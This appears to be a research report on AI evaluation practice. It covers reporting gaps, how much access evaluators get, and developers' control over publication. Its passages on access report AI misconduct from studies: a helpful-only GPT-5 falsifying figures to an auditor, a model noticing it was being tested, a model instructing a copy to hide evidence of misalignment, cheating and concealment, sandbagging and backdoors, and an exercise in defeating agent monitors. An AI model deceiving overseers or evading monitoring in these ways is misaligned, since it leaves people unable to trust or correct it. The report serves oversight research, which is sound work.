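Reuel and colleagues measured how often public results come with the information readers need. To draw up a list of items that should accompany a score, they reviewed 52 papers that recommend ways to evaluate AI or report the results, and interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff. They built software that collects published results and checks which of these items are present. The software covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and nearly 102,000 results from 30 organisations.

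Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method that the researchers looked at, 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to rerun the test. For an ordinary test, there were only two such settings: temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. Temperature was missing in 93.9% of cases and maximum length in 95.6%. For tests of agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in many steps, the list also included the harness, the evaluation plan and the evaluation's limits. None of the agent results came with a plan or limits.

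In 180 cases, both a developer and an outside evaluator had published results for the same model on the same benchmark. The outside evaluators disclosed 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers disclosed none. The benchmark descriptions also lacked detail, with the median benchmark providing only 10.7% of the information the researchers looked for, or about three of their 28 items.

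These figures probably overstate how much evaluators fail to disclose. The software draws on leaderboards, shared databases and volunteer contributions, so a setting reported only in a paper's appendix could count as missing. One of the 28 items is a maintenance status that the project itself introduced and that developers supply voluntarily, so it isn't surprising that nobody had filled it in. The data also consist of public benchmark scores, so they can't show how well SecureBio or METR document their confidential pre-release work. Still, readers who must search appendices for a temperature setting are not much better off than if it were missing, and even a much lower figure than 96.5% would be poor for such basic information.

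The missing settings matter most when two organisations disagree. Such disagreements are rare, mainly because only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. But where the researchers could compare scores from several organisations on the same metric, 94 of 181 groups differed by more than their 5% threshold. Some of these gaps may be due to chance, since the threshold doesn't adjust for the number of questions in each test, and two runs of 100 questions can easily differ by five points. Others may come from different prompts or settings, but nobody can tell which gaps these are unless the settings are reported.

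*Audit Cards* (2025) examined reports by evaluators and auditors. It proposes that these reports describe six things: who the auditor is, the scope, the methods, the resources and access, the integrity of the process, and any review of the work. Most of the existing reports it analysed left out important context, such as the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the type of access they had. So details are missing from these reports as well as from leaderboards, where the table might not have room for them.

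### What NAAIMES and NIST add

The NAAIMES guidance of July 2026 builds on three principles of test design from NIST AI 800-2, which the US standards agency issued as a draft in January 2026. Results should be comparable across models, tests should resemble real use where practical, and evaluators should balance thoroughness against cost. NAAIMES shares OpenAI's concern that identical conditions may not show each model at its best. It wants evaluators to mark all models by the same criteria, but to decide whether to use the same prompts based on the purpose of the test.

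NAAIMES adds detail on the steps between a first trial and a published number, where many of the errors above begin. It asks evaluators to record every change they make to a prompt or setting, why they made it and what effect it had. It also asks them to keep the exact version of their code and complete logs of inputs and outputs for both the model and the judge, with each run labelled as a trial, a tuning run or the final test. An outsider with access to these records could check whether an evaluator had reported the best of fifteen runs without disclosing the others, but NAAIMES does not ask evaluators to publish the logs.

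It also describes preregistration as best practice, with evaluators writing down their plan before they collect any data. In the NAAIMES version, evaluators draft and approve both the experiments and the outline of the results before they start work on the model. An evaluator with only four days of access could do this beforehand without losing testing time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calls for a public plan that includes the failure rate the test should be able to detect and the criteria for a decision. An evaluator who had promised to detect failures at a rate of one in a thousand would struggle to present 300 clean answers as a success, because a sample that small would probably miss failures that rare.

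The guidance covers only automated tests, mostly of capabilities, and assumes that the evaluator is using an existing benchmark. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. It discusses agents briefly and refers evaluators to other documents, including NIST AI 800-2, for the details. It therefore doesn't cover much of the work on severe risks, such as SecureBio's safeguard test, or most of the difficulties METR had with GPT-5.6 Sol. The institutes, which plan to cover agents next, chose automated tests because new evaluators will probably start with them.

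Earlier discussions in the same network focused more on the finished report. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records agreement that evaluators should describe each test separately, including how they elicited the model's abilities, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. Separate descriptions stop a strong result on one test from lending credibility to a weak result on another. Outside government, the *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reported on Evals-consensus, a new initiative that also aims to build agreement on evaluation practices.

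### Do templates encourage box-ticking?

The network's members agreed that report templates are useful but did not agree on how flexible they should be. ISED recommends templates but worries that overly rigid ones could encourage gaming or hold back new methods.

Both worries are reasonable. An evaluator could truthfully tick "human review of automated scores" after reading three answers out of ten thousand. If customers or regulators started to compare evaluators by how many boxes they filled, evaluators would have a reason to fill boxes instead of improving their tests. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their own completeness score measures whether information is present, not whether the test was rigorous. A rigid form also suits some evaluations badly. Temperature matters for a quiz but is irrelevant to a review of a company's risk report, and an evaluator could spend an afternoon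 explaining why twelve fields don't apply instead of testing. Reuel and colleagues also note that evaluators have historically not adopted such forms widely.

Templates are useful because readers rarely notice what a report leaves out. A well-written account of a test can omit the number of attempts without anyone noticing, but an empty field in a template is easy to see. A template can't make a test good, but it makes some bad tests easier to recognise. Reuel and colleagues needed a common list to find that nearly every result lacks a basic setting.

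Better questions also make box-ticking harder. An evaluator who read only three answers could tick yes to "Did people check the scores?" If the question were "How many answers did people check, and how often did they disagree with the automated judge?", the evaluator would have to disclose the number or lie, and lying in a published report is riskier than ticking yes after a minimal check.

A template doesn't have to be rigid either. *Frontier Lag* would require three items and ask for the other ten on its list only where they apply. Reuel and colleagues don't require evaluators to fill in every field, and they award no grades. Their software fills in what it can from existing sources and shows readers the gaps in plain language, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." This leaves evaluators free to describe an unusual test in their own words and gives them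 no score to chase. But if an evaluator leaves most of the fields empty, the only consequence is that readers can see the gaps.

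## How does an evaluator's access limit what its results show?

An evaluator can document every prompt and setting and still miss a dangerous capability because the developer didn't provide what the test needed. This matters most when a test finds nothing. An evaluator who gets a model to write working attack code through an ordinary chat window has shown that the model can write it, and deeper access would add little. But if the attempt fails, readers need to know whether the test would have found the ability if the model had it.

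In an invented example, one model in ten has a certain dangerous capability, and a test raises a false alarm on 5% of safe models. Out of 1,000 models, 900 are safe, and 855 of those get a clean result. With limited access, the evaluator detects only 40% of the 100 dangerous models, so the other 60 also get a clean result. Of the 915 clean results, 60, or 6.6%, belong to dangerous models. With deeper access, the evaluator detects 90% of the dangerous models and misses ten, so only 10 of 865 clean results, or 1.2%, belong to dangerous models. After a clean result in either case, the evaluator could truthfully report that it found no dangerous capability.

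The chance of danger was 10% before any test, so the limited test removed about a third of it and the deeper test nearly nine-tenths. In general, if p is the share of models that are dangerous, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the chance of danger after a clean result is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

How much a clean result shows depends heavily on what share of such models are dangerous to begin with. If half were, a model with a clean result would still have a 39% chance of being dangerous if the evaluator had limited access, and just under 10% if the evaluator had deeper access.

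Nobody has good figures for d in real evaluations. An evaluator could estimate it by running the test on models trained to hide a known capability, but a method that works on those might fail on a model that acquired the capability in some other way. Evaluators can therefore rarely report a percentage like 6.6% or 1.2%, but they can describe the access they had, which helps readers judge how thorough the search was.

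### The parts of access

A developer can be generous with one kind of access and withhold another. The most basic kind is access to the right version of the model, since only an evaluator with the final snapshot can report how the released model behaves. Evaluators also need time, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that these two needs can conflict, because an evaluator who starts a month before release may be testing a model that changes before launch.

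Developers also use models internally that the public never sees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without human knowledge (*Progress Report March*, 2026). Tests of the companies' public products could not have supported this conclusion.

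Turning a model's safeguards off can greatly change an evaluation's results. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports tests of both GPT-5 and a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Across 24 test environments, GPT-5 acted deceptively 2.46% of the time and the helpful-only version 28.36%. In one environment, the model had to report measurements to an auditor when honest figures could lead regulators to shut the organisation down. GPT-5 reported a false value in 3% of runs, and the helpful-only version in 93%. With access only to GPT-5, Apollo Research couldn't have measured this difference.

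An evaluator needs to see each safeguard separately to find out which ones work. An ordinary user who gets a refusal can't tell whether it came from the model or a separate filter. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government institutes several versions of their filters, along with details of the filters' design and known weaknesses.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often show users only a summary. Apollo Research had access to GPT-5's reasoning and found that it discussed how the test would be graded in 48% of samples. In 14% of samples, the reasoning identified the test as one of alignment, roughly whether the model behaves honestly and as its developer intended. Apollo therefore couldn't rule out that GPT-5 behaves better in tests than in ordinary use.

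Access to the same text let Apollo correct a mistake. Apollo had reported in the system card that GPT-5 was less likely to deceive in samples where it recognised a test, which suggested that the model was behaving well because it knew it was being tested. After improving its grading, Apollo found that differences between the environments explained the pattern, and it no longer regards the pattern as clear evidence of that effect.

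METR (2025) found that when a model needed written reasoning to make use of a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice. But if a developer penalises incriminating reasoning during training, the model may learn to leave it out. METR was reassured that OpenAI had avoided this with GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator can't tell from the reasoning itself whether a developer has penalised such reasoning, and has to rely on what the developer discloses about training.

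With fine-tuning access, an evaluator can train the model further on examples it chooses. Without this access, it can't show directly that a modest amount of extra training would bring out a hidden ability or undo the safety training. Simon Lermen and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning could efficiently undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, whose weights Meta had published. Charnock and colleagues argue that fine-tuning access is especially valuable when customers will be able to fine-tune the model themselves.

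Some evaluators can also see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each piece of text. Suppose a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who sees only the model's answers needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With log-probabilities, an evaluator who knows what the answer would look like could estimate the rate from very few queries.

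With access to a model's weights and internal activity, evaluators can look for problems that don't show in its outputs. One is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An evaluator who doesn't know the trigger will almost certainly never type it. Another is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, that neither the model's answers nor its reasoning reveal. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which these methods uncovered harmful behaviour that testing through inputs and outputs had missed entirely. However, the evidence comes from models with public weights, and as of January 2026 outside evaluators had not tried such methods on a closed commercial model.

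Documents and interviews provide evidence about the developer that access to the model cannot replace. OpenAI told METR about incidents during its internal use of AI, including a model's attempts to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR would have been very unlikely to discover those incidents by prompting the model. Interviews can also show whether employees follow the company's written rules. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a habit of cutting corners that auditors learn about only by talking to staff.

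Finally, evaluators need enough time and computing power to use the access they have. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat failed runs, so they tend to find only obvious problems. Query limits have a similar effect. An evaluator needs about 3,000 answers without a failure to rule out a failure rate above one in a thousand. If the developer allows 500 queries a day, that takes six days, longer than SecureBio had with Astra.

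More of one kind of access can sometimes make up for less of another. For instance, log-probabilities let an evaluator with little time get precise results from fewer queries. But a complete description of the training data won't reliably expose a backdoor, and an evaluator with only four days can make little use of a thousand pages of documents.

### Two scales for describing access

Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three access levels, which they match to the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

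| | AL1: black-box access, minimal information | AL2 adds: grey-box access, substantial information | AL3 adds: white-box access, comprehensive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release; snapshots from training; helpful-only version; full reasoning; control over whether filters are on | Unfiltered fine-tuning; control over how the model picks its words; log-probabilities; the filters' responses | Full access to internal activity and filters; fine-tuning with the evaluator's own measure of error |
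| Training data | Excluded topics and sources; topics with both harmful and harmless uses; intended behaviour; areas covered in fine-tuning and safety training | Nothing further | Detailed contents; how the developer selected the data and protected safety |
| Deployment | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions); the model's tools and permissions | Non-public settings for tools and data connections; settings used when the model runs | Design of the software around the model, including how it filters outside sources |
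| Developer's own tests | Statements about conflicting results, dangerous tendencies and elicitation | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts; analysis of how well safeguards work |
| Safeguards | List of safeguards; filter design, refusal rules and performance | Nothing further | Filter thresholds; safety training data; rules on employees' access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

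The authors suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for releases with a large jump in capability. AL3 may suit even larger jumps, especially if the release decision depends on the result. They think developers could offer AL2 today.

Even AL1 requires much more access than sending inputs and reading outputs. SecureBio's four days with Astra would have been too short to meet AL1, whatever else OpenAI provided.

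The labels can also mislead, because papers define them differently. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) adopted the three levels in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for RUSI, a British defence think tank. But they put raw reasoning and system prompts in AL2, while Charnock and colleagues put both in AL1. An evaluator that reports "AL1 access" should therefore also list what it received.

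Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels, which measure how much confidence readers can have in an audit's conclusions. The level depends only partly on the auditor's access.

| Level | Duration and access | What auditors can detect | What they can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, with reasoning and some output probabilities; control over filters; some documents and key staff | Dangers that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic safeguard failures | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
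| AAL-2: moderate assurance | Months at least; partial access to internals; samples of logs and training data; decision records, past incidents and interviews across the company | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3: high assurance | Several years; full access to all models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any process or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
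| AAL-4: very high assurance | Continuous; logs that reveal tampering; hardware checks; several audit teams; short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade checks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

The authors recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They wrote in January 2026 that auditors could already carry out AAL-1 audits and might manage AAL-2 by mid-2026. They thought large investments might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but called both dates uncertain. The cost estimates are also very uncertain.

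At AAL-1, auditors accept most of the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, they check a sample but assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. They aim to rule out serious deception by a company determined to cheat only at AAL-4. A good AAL-1 result is therefore weak evidence against fraud, even if the auditors did everything the level requires.

An evaluator can also have excellent access to a model but know little about the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can mislead readers. The company may run a riskier model internally than the one it submitted. It may loosen a filter after the audit. It may combine individually safe parts into an unsafe system. Or it may secure its public product but store the weights carelessly, so that a thief could run the model without its safeguards. An evaluator with AL3 access to one model would miss most of these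 problems unless it looked beyond that model.

### How access has changed since 2024

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that rigorous assessments may require access to a model's internals, along with information about its training and safety filters. Hurel and colleagues summarise several of the paper's arguments. An evaluator can try only a limited number of inputs, and the choice of inputs can bias the results. An evaluator who knows nothing about a model's design may also misidentify what causes a behaviour.

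Some evaluators now get much more than a model's inputs and outputs. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final snapshot, a version without safeguards, the raw reasoning, instructions for using OpenAI's coding harness, and updated answers to a questionnaire. METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025, also drew on reasoning text, but METR relied on OpenAI's assertions too, about the model's expected capabilities and what might have influenced its behaviour in training. Such assertions can improve an assessment, but readers should know when an evaluator has to rely on the developer's claims without verifying them.

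Some newer evaluations cover the developer's systems as well as its models. In March 2026, METR published a report on its attempt to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents.

Such access was still unusual at the end of 2025, when most evaluators could only query the model, according to Brundage and colleagues. Charnock and colleagues report that even well-known evaluators such as Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found no developer that appeared to have offered more than 20 business days.

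GPT-5 sometimes recognised when it was being tested, which has also strengthened the case for deeper access. Apollo Research would like to insert or suppress this awareness in the model's reasoning and see whether its behaviour changes, which requires control over the reasoning as well as the ability to read it.

METR describes a related limit in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. The model sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but METR was partly reassured because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. If a later model shows much less misbehaviour, it may be safer or just better at evading OpenAI's monitoring. METR considers the difference "impossible to validate" through traditional testing before release, because validation would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

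### Can developers give deeper access safely?

Developers have good reasons to be cautious about granting access. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that an outsider may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design by analysing log-probabilities. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. If a list of prompts that defeat the filters leaked, many other people could use it. Evaluators who work with several companies may accidentally pass trade secrets between them. Developers also have to assign staff to supervise the access, often just before a release.

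Hurel and colleagues examined these worries in workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google, which has an interest in how much access developers must give, supported the project. The authors identify seven security risks:

- theft of the model
- theft of enough knowledge to rebuild it
- tampering with the model
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure of sensitive information
- stolen login details
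- access that continues after it should have ended

They then rated how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. The ability to change a model's internals had the highest overall risk rating. Read-only access to internals was rated high for theft and accidental exposure, but medium for bypassing safeguards. Ordinary querying had one of the lowest overall ratings but a high one for bypassing safeguards, so developers already accept some serious risk when they sell access to the public. The researchers call the ratings indicative and note that some of the threats are hypothetical.

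Most of the real incidents in the RUSI paper don't involve evaluators. One involved a former Google employee whom US prosecutors accused of stealing trade secrets, and another involved hackers who stole login tokens from a customer-service chatbot. The closest case involves LLaMA, a model that Meta distributed to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The complete model, including its weights, then appeared on a public file-sharing network. This leak is a strong argument against sending weights to many outsiders, but a much weaker one against letting a few evaluators study them on the developer's own servers.

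Many of the proposed safeguards depend on this difference. Hurel and colleagues recommend session logs, physical security keys, passwords that expire automatically, and secure hardware environments from which evaluators can't export a model. They also recommend contracts that require evaluators to destroy data and report breaches. They make developers responsible for all the technical measures, and developers and evaluators jointly responsible for most of the others. A developer that refuses access on security grounds could therefore often do much itself to solve the problem.

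Brundage and colleagues point to the "clean rooms" used in company mergers, where selected people examine secret information under controlled conditions. They also want clean rooms for AI evaluation to stop developers from watching or influencing the tests.

Experts disagree about how risky fine-tuning is. Charnock and colleagues believe AL2, which includes fine-tuning, is unlikely to pose significant security risks. Hurel and colleagues class fine-tuning as a way of changing the model's internals, which they consider the most dangerous kind of access. The risk depends largely on how access is arranged. An evaluator who fine-tunes an isolated copy can't alter the model that customers use, but the altered copy could still do harm if someone stole it.

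The more ambitious tools are not ready for routine use. Brundage and colleagues report that the nonprofit OpenMined has tested software for private evaluations with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. Security is therefore a fairly strong reason to withhold the weights of the largest models for now, but a weaker reason to withhold full reasoning or a version without safeguards, since OpenAI has already provided both.

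Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, when a company refuses access without adequate justification. For an AI evaluator, this could mean reporting that the evidence doesn't support the developer's safety claim, instead of publishing a favorable result from the tests it could run.

### Testing without permission

Outsiders can also test a model without asking its developer. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists three evaluations with no company involvement. They covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen. Both developers publish the weights of many of their models, so an evaluator can study those models more deeply than most commercial ones. The evaluator still won't see internal documents or versions the developer has kept private.

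An outsider testing a closed model needs an account and has to accept the terms of service. A researcher who tests safeguards by trying to get instructions for a weapon looks much like a criminal who wants them, so the company may suspend the account or threaten legal action. Brundage and colleagues warn that fear of either can discourage researchers from running a test or publishing what they found.

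In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to commit to a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith safety research from lawsuits, and a technical one, which would protect it from account suspensions. Researchers need both, because a developer that promised not to sue could still cut off their access halfway through a test.

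People could call themselves researchers to escape punishment for misuse, so Brundage and colleagues would protect only those who follow published testing rules, disclose problems responsibly and don't steal or misuse sensitive information. In a dispute, the researcher would have to show that they had met these conditions. The authors also warn against a liability gap, in which neither the developer nor an auditor is responsible for harm that the audit should have covered.

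Even without a law, developers could publish permission for certain kinds of testing, provide a place to report problems and promise not to retaliate, as many companies already do for researchers who find security flaws in software. But a safe harbour protects only the use of access that researchers already have, so it wouldn't give them the model's raw reasoning, internal documents or a version of the model without safeguards.

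### What an access statement should contain

METR begins its report on GPT-5.6 Sol with a short list of what OpenAI provided, which shows that METR could test the model without safeguards and read its reasoning. METR doesn't state how many days it had or whether OpenAI refused any requests. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to describe what the auditors left out and why, including cases where the company denied access.

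A full access statement would cover:

- **Model:** the exact versions tested, and whether the developer released the same ones.
- **Safeguards:** which were on and which were off in each test.
- **Reasoning and internals:** whether the evaluator saw the full reasoning, a summary or none, and whether it could fine-tune the model, read log-probabilities or inspect the internals.
- **Documents and staff:** what the evaluator read, which roles it interviewed, and which of the developer's statements it checked or took on trust.
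- **Time and compute:** the dates, the number of days with working access, and any limits on queries or computing power.
- **Refusals:** what the evaluator asked for and didn't get, with the developer's reason.
- **Effect:** which conclusions these limits weaken, and whether they make the model look safer or more dangerous than it may be.

The evaluator in the invented example might write: "We spent four working days testing the release version and a version without safeguards. We could read the model's full reasoning. The developer refused our request to fine-tune the model, citing security, and we didn't have time for our hardest tasks, so we may have missed capabilities that need more time or training to bring out." Readers still couldn't calculate the exact chance of danger, but they would know that "We found no dangerous capability" came from a limited search. If a contract prevents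 the evaluator from describing its access in this much detail, the evaluator should say so.

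## Who decides what is published and what is withheld?

Even if an evaluator has weeks with a model, tests it well and describes its access honestly, its contract with the developer largely determines whether the public learns what it found. The contract can give the developer any combination of five powers: to forbid publication, delay it, edit the wording, redact passages, and summarise the findings in its own document. The sentence "the developer reviewed this report" therefore means little to readers who don't know which of these powers the developer had.

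### Five powers over one report

A hypothetical evaluation consists of 20 simulated attacks on computer networks. The release version of the model refuses all 20, while a version without safeguards completes three, including one that no earlier model had completed. Someone could use any of the five powers to make this evaluation misleading without anyone writing a false sentence.

If a developer forbids one evaluator from publishing its findings, the developer's system card might describe only two other evaluators, who found nothing worrying, and readers would have no reason to suspect that there was a third.

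A developer that can delay a report but not block it might release the model in June and hold the report until September. By then customers have built products on the model, and the developer can truthfully reply that it has replaced the version the evaluator tested. A short delay with a fixed end is often reasonable because it gives the developer time to fix a weakness before criminals read about it, but an open-ended delay is hard to distinguish from a refusal to publish.

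If the developer controls the wording, it could replace "completed three attacks, including one that no earlier model had managed" with "failed 17 of the 20 attacks". Both are correct, but the second omits the comparison with earlier models and would worry readers less.

Redaction can do even more damage. The version without safeguards isn't a public product, so the developer might class every result from it as confidential. The report would then contain only a 100% refusal rate, which readers could easily mistake for a finding about the model's ability rather than its safeguards.

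Finally, the developer could leave the report unchanged and write in the system card that outside testers saw the model refuse every attack. More people probably read a system card than an evaluator's website, and on launch day the card may be all that journalists have. Developers always have this power because they write the system card, but they can use it openly. When outsiders reviewed OpenAI's methods for gpt-oss, the company recorded which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

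### What suppression does to the numbers

Suppose evaluators test 100 models, of which 20 have a serious flaw. The tests catch 16 of the 20 and raise no false alarms, so the evaluators write 16 bad reports and 84 clean ones. If they publish everything, readers see that 16% of the reports are bad. If developers suppress three quarters of the bad reports, 12 disappear. Readers then see four bad reports among 88, or 4.5%. Every published report is accurate, but flaws appear less than a third as common as the evaluators found them to be. In general, if b is the true share of bad reports and s is the share of those that developers suppress, the share that readers see is

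b(1 − s) / (1 − bs).

Suppressing bad reports doesn't change the risk for someone considering a model with a clean report. Four of those 84 models are flawed, or 4.8%, either way. The harm comes from the models without a public report. All 12 models whose reports were suppressed are flawed, but the public can't tell them apart from models that nobody tested. Suppose there are also 100 untested models, 20 of them flawed. A customer choosing among the 112 models without a public report would then face a 29% chance of a flaw, rather than the 20% for untested models alone.

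Unlike suppression, which misleads readers about how common flaws are, editing makes each reassuring report less trustworthy. Suppose developers allow all 100 reports to be published but have 12 of the unfavorable ones reworded until they sound clean. Of the 96 reports that now sound clean, 16 (17%) are about flawed models.

### The terms evaluators accept

OpenAI's published contract terms require written approval before publication. They also let evaluators use their work for research or education only if the use isn't commercial and doesn't reveal OpenAI's confidential information. Under the terms, that information covers OpenAI's non-public models, everything those models output, and any work the evaluator creates by using them.

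A model counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released that version or snapshot by the date the evaluator wants to publish. OpenAI may never release an early snapshot or a version without safeguards, so findings about either could remain confidential long after the product launches. In the invented example, the three completed attacks would fall under this clause.

Another excerpt is less restrictive. Its duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and doesn't apply to noncommercial research on the version OpenAI has released to the public. Two years is still a long time to wait for a finding, because newer models may replace the one tested within months.

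The published excerpts of OpenAI's agreements don't set a deadline for approving or refusing a report, though the full agreements may. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and accuracy, but the excerpted terms would let it forbid a report, delay it, or demand changes as a condition of approval. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published reports after OpenAI's review, so it does approve independent work. But those reports don't show how many others it refused, and OpenAI doesn't describe what changed in them during review.

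SecureBio controls its own wording and doesn't let developers cut unfavourable findings. These rules stop it from publishing a flattering version of a report, but they wouldn't entitle it to publish the full version if a contract required the developer's approval and the developer withheld it. To be able to do so, an evaluator needs a contractual right to publish, ideally with a deadline after which the developer's silence counts as consent.

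### What happened to unfavourable antidepressant trials

Measuring selective publication requires a complete list of studies, including unpublished ones. No such list appears to exist for pre-release AI evaluations. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has one for many drug trials, because companies must register with it every trial they intend to use to support an application to sell a drug. They have to specify their methods in advance and later submit the results, including the raw data.

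Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, used these records to check what doctors could read about 12 antidepressants. They took the FDA's verdict on each of 74 trials, with 12,564 patients in total, and looked for a matching journal article. If they found none, they asked the company, eventually by certified letter.

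| FDA's verdict | Trials | Article agrees with the FDA | Article presents the trial as positive against the FDA's verdict | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every article would have counted 48 successes in 51 trials (94%), while the FDA counted 38 in 74 (51%). Turner and colleagues also measured the drugs' average advantage over a placebo in standard deviations, a unit based on how much patients' scores vary. The advantage was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the journals overstated it by 32%. For individual drugs, the overstatement ranged from 11% to 69%.

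The 22 missing trials correspond to the suppressed reports in the invented example, and the 11 with misleading articles to the reworded ones. In each of those 11 trials, the researchers had named a main outcome in advance, and the drug had shown no statistically significant benefit on it. Nine of the articles left that result out, and the other two put it below a more favourable one. A reader could have checked every number in such an article without discovering the problem.

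Some abstracts misled readers too. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* added 31 trials of newer antidepressants to the same 74. It found that 25 negative trials were published in journals, but ten of those were presented as positive because the authors had dropped or swapped outcomes. Of the other 15, five had abstracts that concluded the treatment worked, although the articles reported negative results. A doctor who reads only the abstract is in much the same position as someone who reads about an AI evaluation only in the developer's system card.

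These figures don't show how often a sponsor blocks a report, because Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies and authors had failed to submit their negative results or the journals had rejected them. An AI evaluator can post a report on its own website, so journals usually play no part and the decision lies with the evaluator and the developer. Antidepressants may also be a particularly bad case. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) report in a follow-up, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, that studies of drugs for schizophrenia and anxiety found the same bias to a lesser extent.

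### Hidden variants on an AI leaderboard

The best-documented case in AI involves Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena. Visitors type a prompt, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses these votes to score each model with the Bradley-Terry method, which estimates a model's strength from its wins and losses, accounting for the strength of its opponents.

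Developers can also test unreleased models on Chatbot Arena under made-up names. The operator gives them the results privately and publishes scores only for models that the public can use. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, collected a sample of Arena contests from January to March 2025 and worked out who had made the anonymous models. They found none from academic laboratories, ten from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4.

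A developer that tests many variants and releases the best one benefits from luck, like an evaluator who reports only the best of fifteen prompts. To see how much scores vary, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, though a summary elsewhere in the paper gives an increase of about 100 points for ten variants.

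Many of the authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They say they began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer contests than its commercial rivals, and that Cohere tested private variants only for this research. Their stake in the results is a good reason to check their figures. The leaderboard's operator also raised several objections.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena denied having a secret policy or favouring large companies. It said it had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024, and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. It said it had helped Cohere test nine models since January 2025, including vision models, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. It also called the amount of variation in the paper's simulation arbitrary. It estimated that a developer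 gains about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this advantage shrinks to zero as new votes come in. It attributed the gap between the two identical copies to statistical noise because the confidence intervals around their scores overlapped.

LMArena is right that the confidence intervals overlap, but a developer who picks the best of many noisy scores benefits from the noise. The intervals extended about 21 points in each direction, which implies a standard error of about 11 points. If a developer tested 27 identical copies with independent errors of that size, the best would score about 22 points too high on average, twice LMArena's estimate. In the paper's own test, a smaller gap was enough to pass four models. More votes per model would reduce the advantage.

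LMArena is also right that new votes after release remove the effect of luck, but they don't remove the effect of voters' taste. One of 27 variants may really please Arena's voters more than the others without being any better at writing code or answering medical questions. LMArena sees this as a benefit because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is a fair defence of private testing, but not a reason to keep the other 26 scores secret. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed that LMArena skipped this point in its first reply on social media.

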